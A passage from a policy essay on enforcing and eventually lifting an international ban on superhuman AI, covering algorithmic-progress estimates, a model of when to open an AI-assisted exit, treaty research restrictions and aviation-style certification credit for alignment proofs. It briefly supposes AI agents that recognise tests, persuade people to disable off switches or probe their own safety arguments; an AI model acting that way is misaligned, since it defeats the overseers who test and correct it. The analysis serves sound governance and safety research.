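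A permanent ban on AI improving AI may therefore need lasting limits on human research too. Barnett points out that such limits achieve far less once AI can do the research, so they also depend on the ban.

### How fast efficiency improves

Estimates of the yearly gain differ widely, partly because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3× a year from the falling price of running models, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with two similar figures, including a guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about 6× for modern models. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least training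 so far. On that estimate, the computing power needed for a given capability halves every two months.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 opinion piece for Epoch AI, the researcher Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. Ho calls the evidence shoddy. Companies often don't publish how much computing power they used, and the statistical methods tend to assume that all laboratories have equally good software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds a wide spread when it checks its estimates directly, with models gaining 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on its capability scale at a fixed training budget.

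Other evidence suggests slower progress, at least on small computers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an earlier finding that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much more computing power the models then needed. Combining these experiments with published estimates, they could account for a gain of less than 100× in small training runs. Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help more as training runs grow, mainly the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers.

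If they are right, a hundredfold gain at small scale took more than 11 years rather than four. A cap on training would then hold longer than the usual figures suggest, because it would keep developers below the scale where new methods help most.

But these experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, far below the treaty's thresholds. Epoch AI calculates that the results imply about 2.23× a year at 10²³ operations, but warns that this extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out most gains from better data and from post-training, the further training a model gets after its main run.

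| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain | Years until 10²² operations do the work of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated by Epoch AI | 2.23× | 5.7 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3× | 4.2 |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 6× | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 2.0 |
| MIRI's high estimate | 60× | 1.1 |

Without limits on research, governments should probably expect the gap between the thresholds to close within two to six years. A strict ban on AI improving AI might slow this down. Ho suspects that much of the gain comes from better data, including model-written text and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. A strict ban would forbid both, although a secret project could still distill a model that anyone can download.

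Monitoring could also improve. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring mechanisms built into chips might take two to five years to develop, and inspectors could then monitor chips remotely. Governments can also repair a faulty inspection system. But Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since people can't unlearn an efficient method. A ban therefore probably becomes harder to maintain over time, unless the limits on research work well.

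The search for a theory could add to the danger. The *If Anyone Builds It* website warns that people who study language models would probably learn enough to build much more efficient AI long before they learned enough to align it. A half-finished mathematical theory might have the same effect. Kosoy's advice to leave results that are useful for capabilities until last would reduce this risk but not remove it.

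### A model of when to keep an exit

The longer a ban has to last, the more attractive an AI-assisted exit becomes. A simple model can illustrate the choice, but all its inputs are invented, so the pattern matters more than the numbers.

Let v be the probability that a theory-first route is viable, meaning that a solution exists and humans can find it. If it is viable, the theory arrives at rate λ per year. The ban fails at rate h per year, and a failure before the theory arrives counts as a catastrophe. Governments can also open an AI-assisted exit, which succeeds with probability q and otherwise ends in catastrophe. The model assumes that people recognise a correct theory when they have one.

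Consider a ban without an exit. If the theory is viable, the chance that neither event has happened after t years is e^(−(λ+h)t), and the chance that the theory arrives in the next short interval dt is λ dt. Adding up these chances over all times gives

∫₀^∞ λe^(−(λ+h)t) dt = λ/(λ+h)

so the overall chance of success is vλ/(λ+h). If the theory is not viable, the ban fails sooner or later.

Now suppose that governments open the exit after T years if the ban still holds and no theory has arrived. The chance of success is

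S(T) = v · λ/(λ+h) · (1 − e^(−(λ+h)T)) + q · [v·e^(−(λ+h)T) + (1 − v)·e^(−hT)]

The expression before the plus sign is the chance that the theory is finished within T years and before the ban fails. The expression in square brackets is the chance that governments are still waiting after T years.

If λ = 1/30 and h = 1/50, then on average a viable theory would take 30 years and the ban would last 50. With v = 0.4 and q = 0.3, never exiting succeeds with probability 0.25, and exiting immediately succeeds with probability 0.30. Waiting 20 years before exiting raises the probability to about 0.33, with roughly half coming from the theory and half from the exit.

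If everyone knows that the theory is viable, v = 1. In that case, never exiting gives 0.625. The 20-year fallback gives less, about 0.51, because it gives up on a theory that would probably have been finished.

The two cases differ in what people learn by waiting. Let p be the probability, at a given moment, that the theory is viable. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile if

pλ(1 − q) > hq

The left side is the rate at which the theory arrives, multiplied by the advantage of a finished theory over a risky exit. The right side is the rate at which the ban fails, multiplied by the value of the exit that people would then lose. With the inputs above, waiting is better than exiting as long as p is above about 26 per cent. For someone who starts with p at 40 per cent, it falls with every year that brings no theory and reaches 26 per cent after just under 20 years. If p starts at 100 per cent,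 it never falls, so that person never has a reason to exit.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the inputs | Never exit | Exit now | Exit after 20 years | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 | Exit after about 20 years |
| v = 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 | Exit after about 73 years (0.51) |
| v = 1 | 0.625 | 0.30 | 0.51 | Never exit |
| q = 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.22 | Exit after about 67 years (0.26) |
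| q = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 | Exit now |
| h = 1/200 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Exit after about 68 years (0.46) |
| h = 1/10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.13 | Exit now |
| λ = 1/100 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.25 | Exit now |

With the original inputs, the exit is worth keeping only if governments doubt that the theory is viable, but this doesn't hold for all inputs. When they are certain that it is viable (v = 1), never exiting is best only if q is below λ/(λ+h). For a ban that lasts ten years on average, that limit is 0.25 and q is above it, so governments should exit immediately even though they know that humans could finish the theory, because the ban is too likely to end first.

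If there is any doubt about the theory, some exit date is always better than none, but that date may be so late that it hardly matters. With q = 0.1, the best date raises the chance of success only from 0.25 to 0.26, and a fallback after 20 years lowers that chance.

The model keeps h constant, although better algorithms would probably make the ban more fragile over time. It also keeps q constant, although 20 years of alignment research by humans might make the exit safer even if they never finished the theory. And it leaves out partial results, which would be much better evidence about whether the theory is viable than the passing of time.

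It also treats the exit's chance of success as independent of the theory's viability. If humans can't find a theory because alignment is extremely hard, AI may fail too. If q stays at 0.3 when the theory is viable but falls to 0.1 when it isn't, the 20-year fallback succeeds slightly less than 25 per cent of the time, which is no better than never exiting.

### Pressure to use a reserve exit early

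An exit written into a ban would give everyone who wants more capable AI something to campaign for, but the model assumes that governments can leave it alone until they need it. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, and thinks the temptation may be especially strong for models that can automate AI research, because their danger is less obvious than that of models that could directly cause a catastrophe. An exit for alignment research would probably permit such models. States that expected the exit to open might also keep chips and trained staff ready, which would make it easier for them to break the ban.

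Lifting the ban too early would be hard to undo. Barnett explains that ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on different machines, and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Even a government that deleted every copy of a dangerous model might have no way to prove it to its rivals.

Suppose the model is changed so that opening the exit too early always ends in catastrophe, and pressure makes this as likely as all the other ways the ban can fail combined. The failure rate then doubles to 1/25 a year. The chance of success with a 20-year fallback drops from 0.33 to just under 0.25, so the exit loses all its value.

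However, leaving an exit clause out of the treaty would not remove the pressure. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could still agree to amend or end the ban. If they feared that a covert project was close to success, they might do so in a hurry, without any agreed standard for the AI research that followed. Scher and colleagues think requiring consensus would protect the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it, and the same rule could protect an exit clause.

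As long as the theory's viability is in doubt, an exit with demanding conditions therefore seems better than none. If the theory looked clearly achievable while the ban lasted, governments would do better to remove the exit, because it would still attract pressure but have little remaining benefit.

### Enforcing the ban with aligned AI

A finished theory would change who can enforce the ban, because Kosoy's plan leads to an AI defence system. She objected to the butlerian metastrategy because building such a system without transformative AI is probably harder than alignment. *AI Alignment Metastrategy* adds that the system would have to stop people from creating unaligned AI, rather than disable it afterwards.

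If she is right, the ban would be hardest to keep while people were still working on the theory, and much easier once they had an aligned superhuman system to help them. In the model, the defence system would bring h close to zero. Monitoring might then last far longer than predicted on the *If Anyone Builds It* website.

Kosoy doesn't describe how the defence system would work, so her claim is hard to assess. An aligned superhuman system could presumably find hidden chips, protect computers against theft and recognise forbidden research much better than human inspectors. But a ban on AI improving AI would also stop the system from upgrading itself, while an outlaw's AI could keep improving. The defence system would start far ahead, but it would have to catch outlaw projects early, or humans would have to keep improving it.

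Catching projects early requires knowing what people do with their computers. If better algorithms let anyone train dangerous AI at home, the system would have to watch home computers. Scher and colleagues consider it wrong for human inspectors to do this. An aligned system might report violations and keep everything else private, but people would need good reasons to trust whoever controlled it. Governments could reduce the need for this surveillance by keeping the limits on human research, which would keep dangerous AI expensive to train, but they may then have to watch researchers instead.

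### The benefits a lasting ban gives up

While humans work on the theory, the world has to do without superhuman AI, but it could still use less capable AI. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models, and its technical body could approve larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that "Tool AI" could provide much of what people hope for from superhuman systems. Such tools could be very capable but would never combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He expects them to transform medicine and speed up science under human control. He accepts that humanity may one day choose to build more powerful systems, but only after it has the scientific understanding and the institutions to do so safely.

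Kosoy's point about the enormous value of transformative AI is compatible with this, because tools might provide most of the benefits people want this century but only a small part of what is possible in the long run. People lose less by waiting for a theory if the tools can do more.

If people discount later success at a rate r per year, the effect in the model is the same as raising the failure rate by r, so never exiting is worth vλ/(λ+h+r). With r at 2 per cent a year and v = 0.4, exiting immediately is worth 0.30, the 20-year fallback 0.25 and never exiting 0.18. Even this modest discount therefore reverses the advice to wait.

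If people know that the theory is viable, never exiting is still worth 0.45 at a discount rate of 2 per cent. Exiting immediately is better only if the rate is above about 5.8 per cent. Impatience is a much stronger argument for AI-assisted alignment research when nobody knows whether the human route is viable.

Once humans have built an aligned superhuman system, they lose much less by keeping the ban on AI improving AI. Over centuries the loss could still be great, and the website's point that later generations should be free to decide what they become also applies to the ban.

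How freely later governments can change the ban depends on the defence system's instructions. If its builders make it enforce the ban whatever later governments decide, nobody may be able to repeal the ban, and any mistake in its wording would last as long as the ban did. If they instead make it enforce the ban only while the law remains in force, each generation can reconsider. Later governments might then lift the ban too soon, but the people who first wrote it could not be sure that their own judgment was better.

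## How a restriction regime could credit progress in theory

Whoever decides to lift a restriction needs a way to tell a finished theory from an unfinished or mistaken one. Aviation regulators face a smaller version of this problem. They give "certification credit" for some mathematical proofs about aircraft software, so a manufacturer can use those proofs towards getting an aircraft approved. A regime for AI could likewise count theoretical results towards loosening a restriction, but this would be of little use if the regime also outlawed the research.

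### Whether the research would be legal

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed rules on restricting research. Article VIII covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, training methods that work outside monitored facilities, and advances in AI chip design and manufacturing. A division of the treaty's technical body sorts all such research into "Controlled" and "Banned". Governments must monitor controlled research and open it to the division's review. They must prevent banned research, and nobody may fund, supervise, teach or publish it.

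The article covers more than machine learning. The drafters say they may also want to restrict brain-inspired AI, fast genetic algorithms and older symbolic methods if these seem likely to lead to superintelligence. They worry that a treaty aimed only at machine learning would push researchers towards methods it didn't cover.

None of the fifteen articles exempts alignment theory. Article VIII encourages research on specific applications such as drug discovery, provided it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. Article IV lets the technical body authorise otherwise forbidden training runs for safety evaluations. A theory of intelligent agents fits neither exception, because it is general by design and much of it involves no training.

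Such a theory could easily fall under the restriction. Suppose researchers in Kosoy's programme proved that some learning method needs far less computation than the known ones. This would advance the theory, but Article VIII specifically restricts methods that dramatically reduce the computing power needed to develop very capable AI.

Even a theorist who did only legal research would attract attention. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics or now work in adjacent fields, track their employment, and place auditors in selected organisations. As an example of where auditors might go, the article gives projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research, and a group like Kosoy's fits that description well.

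The drafters probably don't want to stop this work. In their outline of how the agreement could unfold, the world turns its resources to alignment research once the restrictions are in force. But that outline is in an appendix and gives researchers no legal protection. The research division could rule that alignment theory is controlled rather than banned, since the draft already lets it interpret and move the boundary. An explicit clause in Article VIII would be safer, because the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can redraw the boundary immediately for thirty days when waiting would endanger security. Few mathematicians would start a twenty-year project that an official could suddenly ban.

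Clear permission might also help enforcement. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to follow many of them, but they admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers could develop a different approach to AI unnoticed. The prospect of credit for their results would give theorists a reason to register instead of hiding to avoid punishment.

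The treaty would put many AI researchers out of work. Its drafters point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. A similar institute could pay AI researchers to work on alignment theory, which badly needs people. It would also bring together the people most able to exploit a dangerous result, so it would need good security.

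### Results that also make AI more capable

Permitting theoretical work is risky because a theory can also help people build more capable AI. The *If Anyone Builds It* website warns that partial understanding would bring more efficient AI before it brought alignment. This seems plausible, because one good insight can make training cheaper, while alignment may require nearly complete understanding.

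The warning is about research on existing models and applies less directly to a theory of agents. A discovery about why a language model wastes computation can be used almost at once, while a theorem about an ideal agent with unlimited computing power has no such use. Because of this difference, theorists could follow Kosoy's advice in *AI Alignment Metastrategy* to leave results with direct uses in capabilities until as late as possible. They could, for instance, start with what it means for an agent to have a goal, then prove that a safe agent exists in principle, however slow, and only then look for fast algorithms.

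Kosoy also argues that her approach fails gracefully if outsiders misuse a result. She hopes people will be able to foresee and avoid the risks of advances based on solid theory, unlike the risks of opaque designs that developers found by trial and error.

Ordering the work can't remove the danger, though. Mathematicians often don't know what a theorem will be good for, and an impatient group could take the early results and skip ahead. The last step of the theory also advances capabilities, since it has to produce a design that runs at a useful speed. At best, a good order postpones the most dangerous results until people know how to use them safely.

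Governments would undermine this if they gave credit for every published theorem, because theorists would then have a reason to publish the most useful ones early. Governments could instead ask each programme to submit a planned order of work, and give credit for results it hands over confidentially. Article IX already requires every member country to set up secure channels for reporting and containing accidental restricted discoveries. A theorist who stumbled on a faster learning algorithm could report it through these channels and still get credit for the part that concerns alignment.

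### What a result must show

John Rushby describes what safety certification has in common across industries in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011). Somebody scrutinises an argument that evidence about a system justifies certain claims about its safety. A theorem can form part of such an argument but not all of it. To earn credit towards building a superhuman system, a theoretical result should come with:

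- a proof that a machine has checked;
- a complete list of its assumptions;
- evidence that a real system satisfies them;
- the range of capabilities for which this evidence holds;
- a statement of whether the guarantee covers successors.

The machine check is the easiest of these to specify. Lean, a proof checker that many mathematicians use, can confirm every step of a proof and list every axiom it relies on, once someone has translated the proof into Lean's formal language. Reviewers then have to trust the checker instead of the author. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, aviation companies generally have to show that a tool is dependable before they can use its output as evidence, and makers of proof tools had rarely done this before NASA commissioned a study of the question in 2014. An AI regime could reduce the risk of accepting a faulty proof by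 running each proof through two checkers written by different teams.

No proof checker can verify that a formal statement means what its readers think it means. An author might define a safe agent as one that never disables its own off switch, and forget that the agent could persuade a person to do it. Lean would accept a proof that the agent is safe in this sense. It would also accept a theorem whose assumptions contradict one another, because anything follows from a contradiction. Reviewers can catch that mistake by asking for an example that satisfies all the assumptions, which Lean can also check. But a toy example would pass this test without showing whether engineers can build a machine that satisfies the assumptions.

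Nayebi's guarantee that an agent will accept shutdown shows how a published result would fare.

| Requirement | Nayebi's guarantee |
|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The paper proves its theorems in ordinary mathematical prose, which someone would have to translate |
| List of assumptions | Mostly explicit, including the gaps between the weights and the limit on how much the agent values the future |
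| Evidence from a real system | Not yet enough, since Nayebi says the results aren't ready for direct use with current language models |
| Range of capabilities | Unlimited on paper if errors stay small, but people must be able to judge the agent's plans for the result on human benefit to hold |
| Successors | Included in the specification, but over many rounds the theorem covers only agents that hardly care about the future |

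The guarantee might earn some credit as a theorem about ideal agents, but far too little to justify a superhuman system. The evidence would be harder to get than the table suggests. Nayebi's bound depends on the largest error in the agent's utilities in any situation. Testers can measure how often errors occur in the situations they try, but they can't rule out a larger error in a situation they haven't tried. Theorists would have to prove a limit on the largest error, or find a version of the theorem that tolerates rare large errors. A list of requirements is useful partly because it exposes well-defined problems like these.

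### Testing a theory about systems that nobody has built

Building a superhuman AI to test a theory of superhuman AI could cause the catastrophe the theory is meant to prevent, so all the evidence has to come from weaker systems.

Kosoy's plan requires tests that would do little harm if the theory were wrong, so a test's safety can't depend on the theory. The obvious candidates are tests on small agents that run in simulated worlds, have no network access, and are too weak to do much harm whatever their goals.

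An experiment can't refute a valid proof. If an agent does something that a theorem says it won't do, either the engineers made a mistake or one of the assumptions is false of that machine. The most informative tests therefore target particular assumptions. For Nayebi's guarantee, researchers could:

- add errors of a known size to an agent's utilities and compare its failure rate with the theoretical limit;
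- narrow the gaps between the weights and watch for the agent to start trading safety for success at its task;
- let the agent write a helper program and check whether the helper stops when someone shuts the agent down;
- train a series of increasingly able agents, and predict the errors of each one from those before it.

In the test with the weights, if an agent misbehaved while the gaps were still large enough, either an assumption would be false or the implementation would contain a mistake. It would not count against the theory if an agent stayed safe after the gaps became too small, because Nayebi's conditions are sufficient for safety but may not be necessary.

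A passed test is usually weaker evidence about a theory than a failed one. Suppose reviewers give a theory a 50 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, a small agent passes the test 95 per cent of the time. If it is wrong, the agent still passes 80 per cent of the time, because the flaw mostly shows up in more capable agents, such as those that can recognise a test. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. A pass raises the reviewers' confidence only from 50 to 54 per cent, whereas a failure cuts it to 20 per cent. Ten passes would raise it to 85 per cent if the tests were independent, but they wouldn't be, since the same flaw could go undetected in all ten.

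A better test is one that a wrong theory would probably fail. If only 20 per cent of wrong theories passed, a single pass would raise confidence to about 83 per cent. Precise numerical predictions can provide such tests, especially when rival theories predict something different.

Repeated trials can show that failures are rare, but only under the conditions of the test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent fails less than once in a million trials, testers need about three million independent trials without a failure. The result is weak evidence about a more capable agent, or about the same agent in situations that the testers didn't sample.

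Under Kosoy's plan, researchers return to the theory if a test fails. They will be tempted to adjust the agent until it passes instead, but a pass obtained that way doesn't support the theory. Governments should therefore make teams register each test and its predicted result in advance, and report every failure.

Under the MIRI draft, tests below 10²² operations would need no approval, as long as the research was legal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only techniques on an official list. An agent based on a new theory would probably use a technique that isn't on the list, so the technical body would have to add it first. Runs above 10²⁴ would need a special exemption.

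An agent based on a better theory might do far more with the same computing power, so a test the draft treats as small might not be safe. The drafters say they would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a system will be able to do before training it. A theory that made such predictions correctly would deserve credit for that alone, because it would make every later test safer.

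However many tests a theory passes, there will be a gap between the strongest system people have tested and the first superhuman one. Kosoy proposes gradually more ambitious tests, which would narrow it. Governments would still have to decide how large a gap to accept, and they should be able to use the theory to work out whether anything important changes between the two systems.

### How aviation gives credit for proofs

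Aviation regulators came to accept proofs in place of some tests gradually. Under DO-178B, the 1992 software standard, a manufacturer could propose a formal proof as an alternative method. But *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) notes that the applicant bore the entire burden of convincing the authorities. Airbus began to bring proof tools into its development teams in 2001 and worked with the authorities to get its proofs accepted. The revised standard, DO-178C, appeared in late 2011 with a supplement, DO-333, that explains how formal analysis can replace some tests.

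*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes how Airbus uses proofs to check software. An engineer writes down in formal logic what each small part of a program must do with its inputs. Once the code is written, a tool tries to prove that it meets these conditions for every permitted input. Airbus has used such proofs instead of testing individual parts for some critical software on the A380, the A350 and the military A400M. Dassault-Aviation has experimented with proving that the flight control software of its Falcon jets copes with abnormal inputs. Setting up the analysis took about a person-month, and it then saved about a person-month on each new release.

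The credit comes with conditions. Companies that rely on tests must measure how much of the code the tests exercise. With proofs, DO-333 asks for four other checks:

- Every requirement has a proof, and someone has justified the proof's assumptions.
- The requirements specify an output for every possible input.
- Data flows through the program only as the designers intended.
- The program contains no code that serves no requirement.

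A proof doesn't lower the standard that the finished program must meet. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), a paper from a user group without official authority, explains that the objectives for verifying the program stay the same when a company uses proofs, and that the company must meet an additional objective when it checks the verification results.

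An AI regime could copy much of this. It could give credit only for what a proof covers and require other evidence for the rest, as Airbus does when it tests whole programs because their high-level requirements aren't formal. It could leave the burden of proof with the applicant and gain experience on minor decisions before writing general rules. About ten years passed between Airbus's first steps and DO-333. Even then, NASA expected companies to need more guidance, so Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies* applies three kinds of formal method to one flight guidance system to show applicants and regulators what acceptable evidence might look like. Governments could commission similar examples for small AI agents long before anyone applied to build a superhuman one.

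The analogy with aircraft software fails on requirements. Moy and Ledinot observe that errors in aircraft software already in service tend to be in the requirements rather than the code, and that formal methods can't detect every missing requirement. Aircraft engineers can at least say what a flight control program should do, whereas working out what to require of a superhuman AI is a large part of the problem.

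A trained neural network would also fail the check for code that serves no requirement, because nobody can trace its billions of parameters back to the designers' requirements. The check therefore favours designs that people build to fit a theory. A misaligned AI might also look for weaknesses in the argument that it is safe, which aircraft software doesn't do.

Aviation also has a long safety record. DO-178B came out in 1992, and when Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013, nobody had since attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements. Regulators could relax one kind of test knowing that the rest of the system worked, but the first superhuman AI would have no record.

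Finally, proofs are optional in aviation. The Forum for Aeronautical Software describes supplements like DO-333 as a way to get credit rather than an extra burden, and drone developers can avoid the parts that require a lot of proof. A manufacturer that can't prove something can test it instead, whereas a team on a theory-first route would have to wait until it could prove its system safe.

### Who should judge

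The technical body, the Executive Council or the scientific community could decide whether a result deserves credit. The MIRI draft gives the two governments on the council the final say on most questions, and gives every member country a representative in the technical body's research division. The Statement on Superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues quote, relies instead on scientific consensus and public support.

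It seems best for experts to judge whether a proof is valid and whether the evidence supports a theory's assumptions, so a scientific panel could report on the five requirements. Experts have no special right to decide how much risk everyone else should bear, so that decision could stay with the two governments. The council could loosen a restriction only after a favourable report. It could still refuse, for example because the public didn't want superhuman AI.

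The panel should be independent of the research division, which would otherwise judge projects it had approved and supervised. Its members also need protection from the council, which under the draft appoints the Director-General for four years but can recall that person at any time. The panel's scientists may have to disappoint both governments, so they should have fixed terms that neither government can cut short.

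If panel members disagree about a proof, a checker can settle the matter. If they doubt an assumption, they can ask for more tests. But neither will help if they disagree about whether the formal definition of safety captures what people care about. The panel should then publish the disagreement, and the restriction should stay until the critics are satisfied or clearly isolated. So few people work on these theories that the people who agree on one might at first be mainly its authors and their friends. Governments could therefore pay outsiders to attack each theory, with prizes for anyone who finds a false assumption or a loophole in a definition.

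Scientific consensus also conflicts with secrecy. Thousands of people would have to read the theory, but a theory good enough to align a superhuman system would probably help someone build one without the safeguards. Machine-checked proofs could partly resolve this conflict. Researchers could publish the definitions, the assumptions and the theorem but keep the algorithm and the proof secret. The United States and China could each verify the secret proof with their own checker. Outsiders could then debate whether the theorem is the right one, though they would have to trust the two governments that the proof is valid.

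A company with a finished design will press for quick approval, and a country whose engineers are behind will press for delay. The draft's consensus rule guards against haste, but it also lets either government block a sound theory for years to keep a rival from benefiting. The treaty could require a government to explain why it rejected a favourable report and defend its reasons at the next review conference. That would embarrass a government acting in bad faith but couldn't force it to agree.

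The draft lets the technical body change training thresholds and research categories unless a council member vetoes the change, so a restriction could be loosened because nobody objected in time. Both governments should have to agree explicitly to any change that depends on an alignment theory.

### What credit should unlock

A regime that gave credit only for a finished theory would offer nothing for decades of partial progress, and it would have no experience of judging theories when the decision mattered most. Smaller permissions could come earlier:

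| What researchers have shown | What they could get |
|---|---|
| A machine-checked theorem about ideal agents | Secure legal status, public funding and permission for small tests |
| Evidence from small agents that the assumptions hold | Approval of the new technique for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations |
| Correct predictions, made in advance, for agents of increasing ability | Larger runs in one closely monitored project |
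| All five requirements for a particular superhuman design | An exception to the ban on superhuman AI for that design |

Each permission should apply only to the design it was granted for, since a change to the design could invalidate an assumption behind the permission. Early permissions are easy to withdraw, but later ones are hard to withdraw because somebody may already have copied the system, so they should require much stronger evidence. Even if nobody ever completes the theory, the scheme's test systems might become more capable than anything else the law allows, which would make them attractive to thieves and to governments thinking of leaving the treaty.

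If the ban on AI improving AI remains, credit for progress in theory could permit only systems that humans build. Inspectors might not be able to tell from a finished system whether a person or an AI designed it, so the builders would have to keep records from the beginning. Under a strict ban, they would have to document that no trained model contributed to the design, while under a loose one they would document who approved each stage and what that person understood about it.

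A proof that also covered a system's successors would not allow anything more under such a ban. It would give lawmakers a reason to consider replacing the ban with a licence rule, but they would decide that separately from whether to allow the first system. Separating these decisions would also make the theory easier to judge, because a panel assessing a fixed system wouldn't have to work out what its distant successors might do.

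### If the theory stalls or proves impossible

If a ban can end only when someone completes a theory of alignment, it needs a rule for what happens if nobody does. Otherwise governments will improvise, probably when the ban is already under strain.

The regime's members would first have to recognise a stall in theoretical progress. The clearest signs would be that several well-funded programmes kept missing their own milestones, or that every promising theorem depended on an assumption that no real machine could satisfy. The panel could report on this before each review conference.

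The restrictions should stay in place if progress on alignment stalls, because a stall doesn't make superhuman AI any safer. Governments should then put more money into other routes that rely on human researchers, such as experiments on existing models or augmenting human intelligence. If those also look unlikely to succeed before the ban fails, an AI-assisted exit becomes worth considering. How soon depends on how likely the theory, the ban and the exit are to succeed, so each review should estimate all three. The treaty should set the conditions for such an exit from the start, when no company has a system waiting for approval.

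An impossibility theorem would need the same scrutiny as a guarantee, including a machine-checked proof and a list of assumptions. Many such theorems, including the undecidability results, are narrower than they sound.

But suppose a theorem survived this scrutiny and showed that no superhuman system anyone could build would meet any acceptable safety standard. Governments should then remove every exit from the ban on superhuman AI, including any AI-assisted one, and concentrate on making the ban last.

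A theorem might show that a safe design exists but that every proof of its safety is too long for people to find unaided. That would be the best argument for using AI to find a way out of the ban, provided people could still understand the proof's definitions and assumptions and leave a proof checker to verify the rest.

Theorists might also find that certainty is impossible but a small risk of failure is achievable. Governments would then have to decide how small the risk must be. Scher and colleagues call a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This comparison suggests a strict standard but doesn't give a number. Governments should agree on one before anyone has a system that almost meets it.
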